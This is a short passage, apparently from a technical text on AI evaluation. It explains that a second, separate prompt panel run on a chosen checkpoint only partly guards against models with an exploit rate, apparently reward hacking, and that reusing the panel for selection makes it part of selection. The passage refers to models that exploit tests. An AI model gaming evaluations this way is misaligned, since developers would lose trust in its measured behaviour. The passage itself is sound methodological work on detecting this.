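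A second panel with different prompts, run only on the chosen checkpoint, is a partial safeguard. A checkpoint with a 5% exploit rate would pass it by luck only about 4% of the time. If the checkpoint fails and the developer chooses another, the second panel has become part of the selection process, so the next choice needs a new panel.
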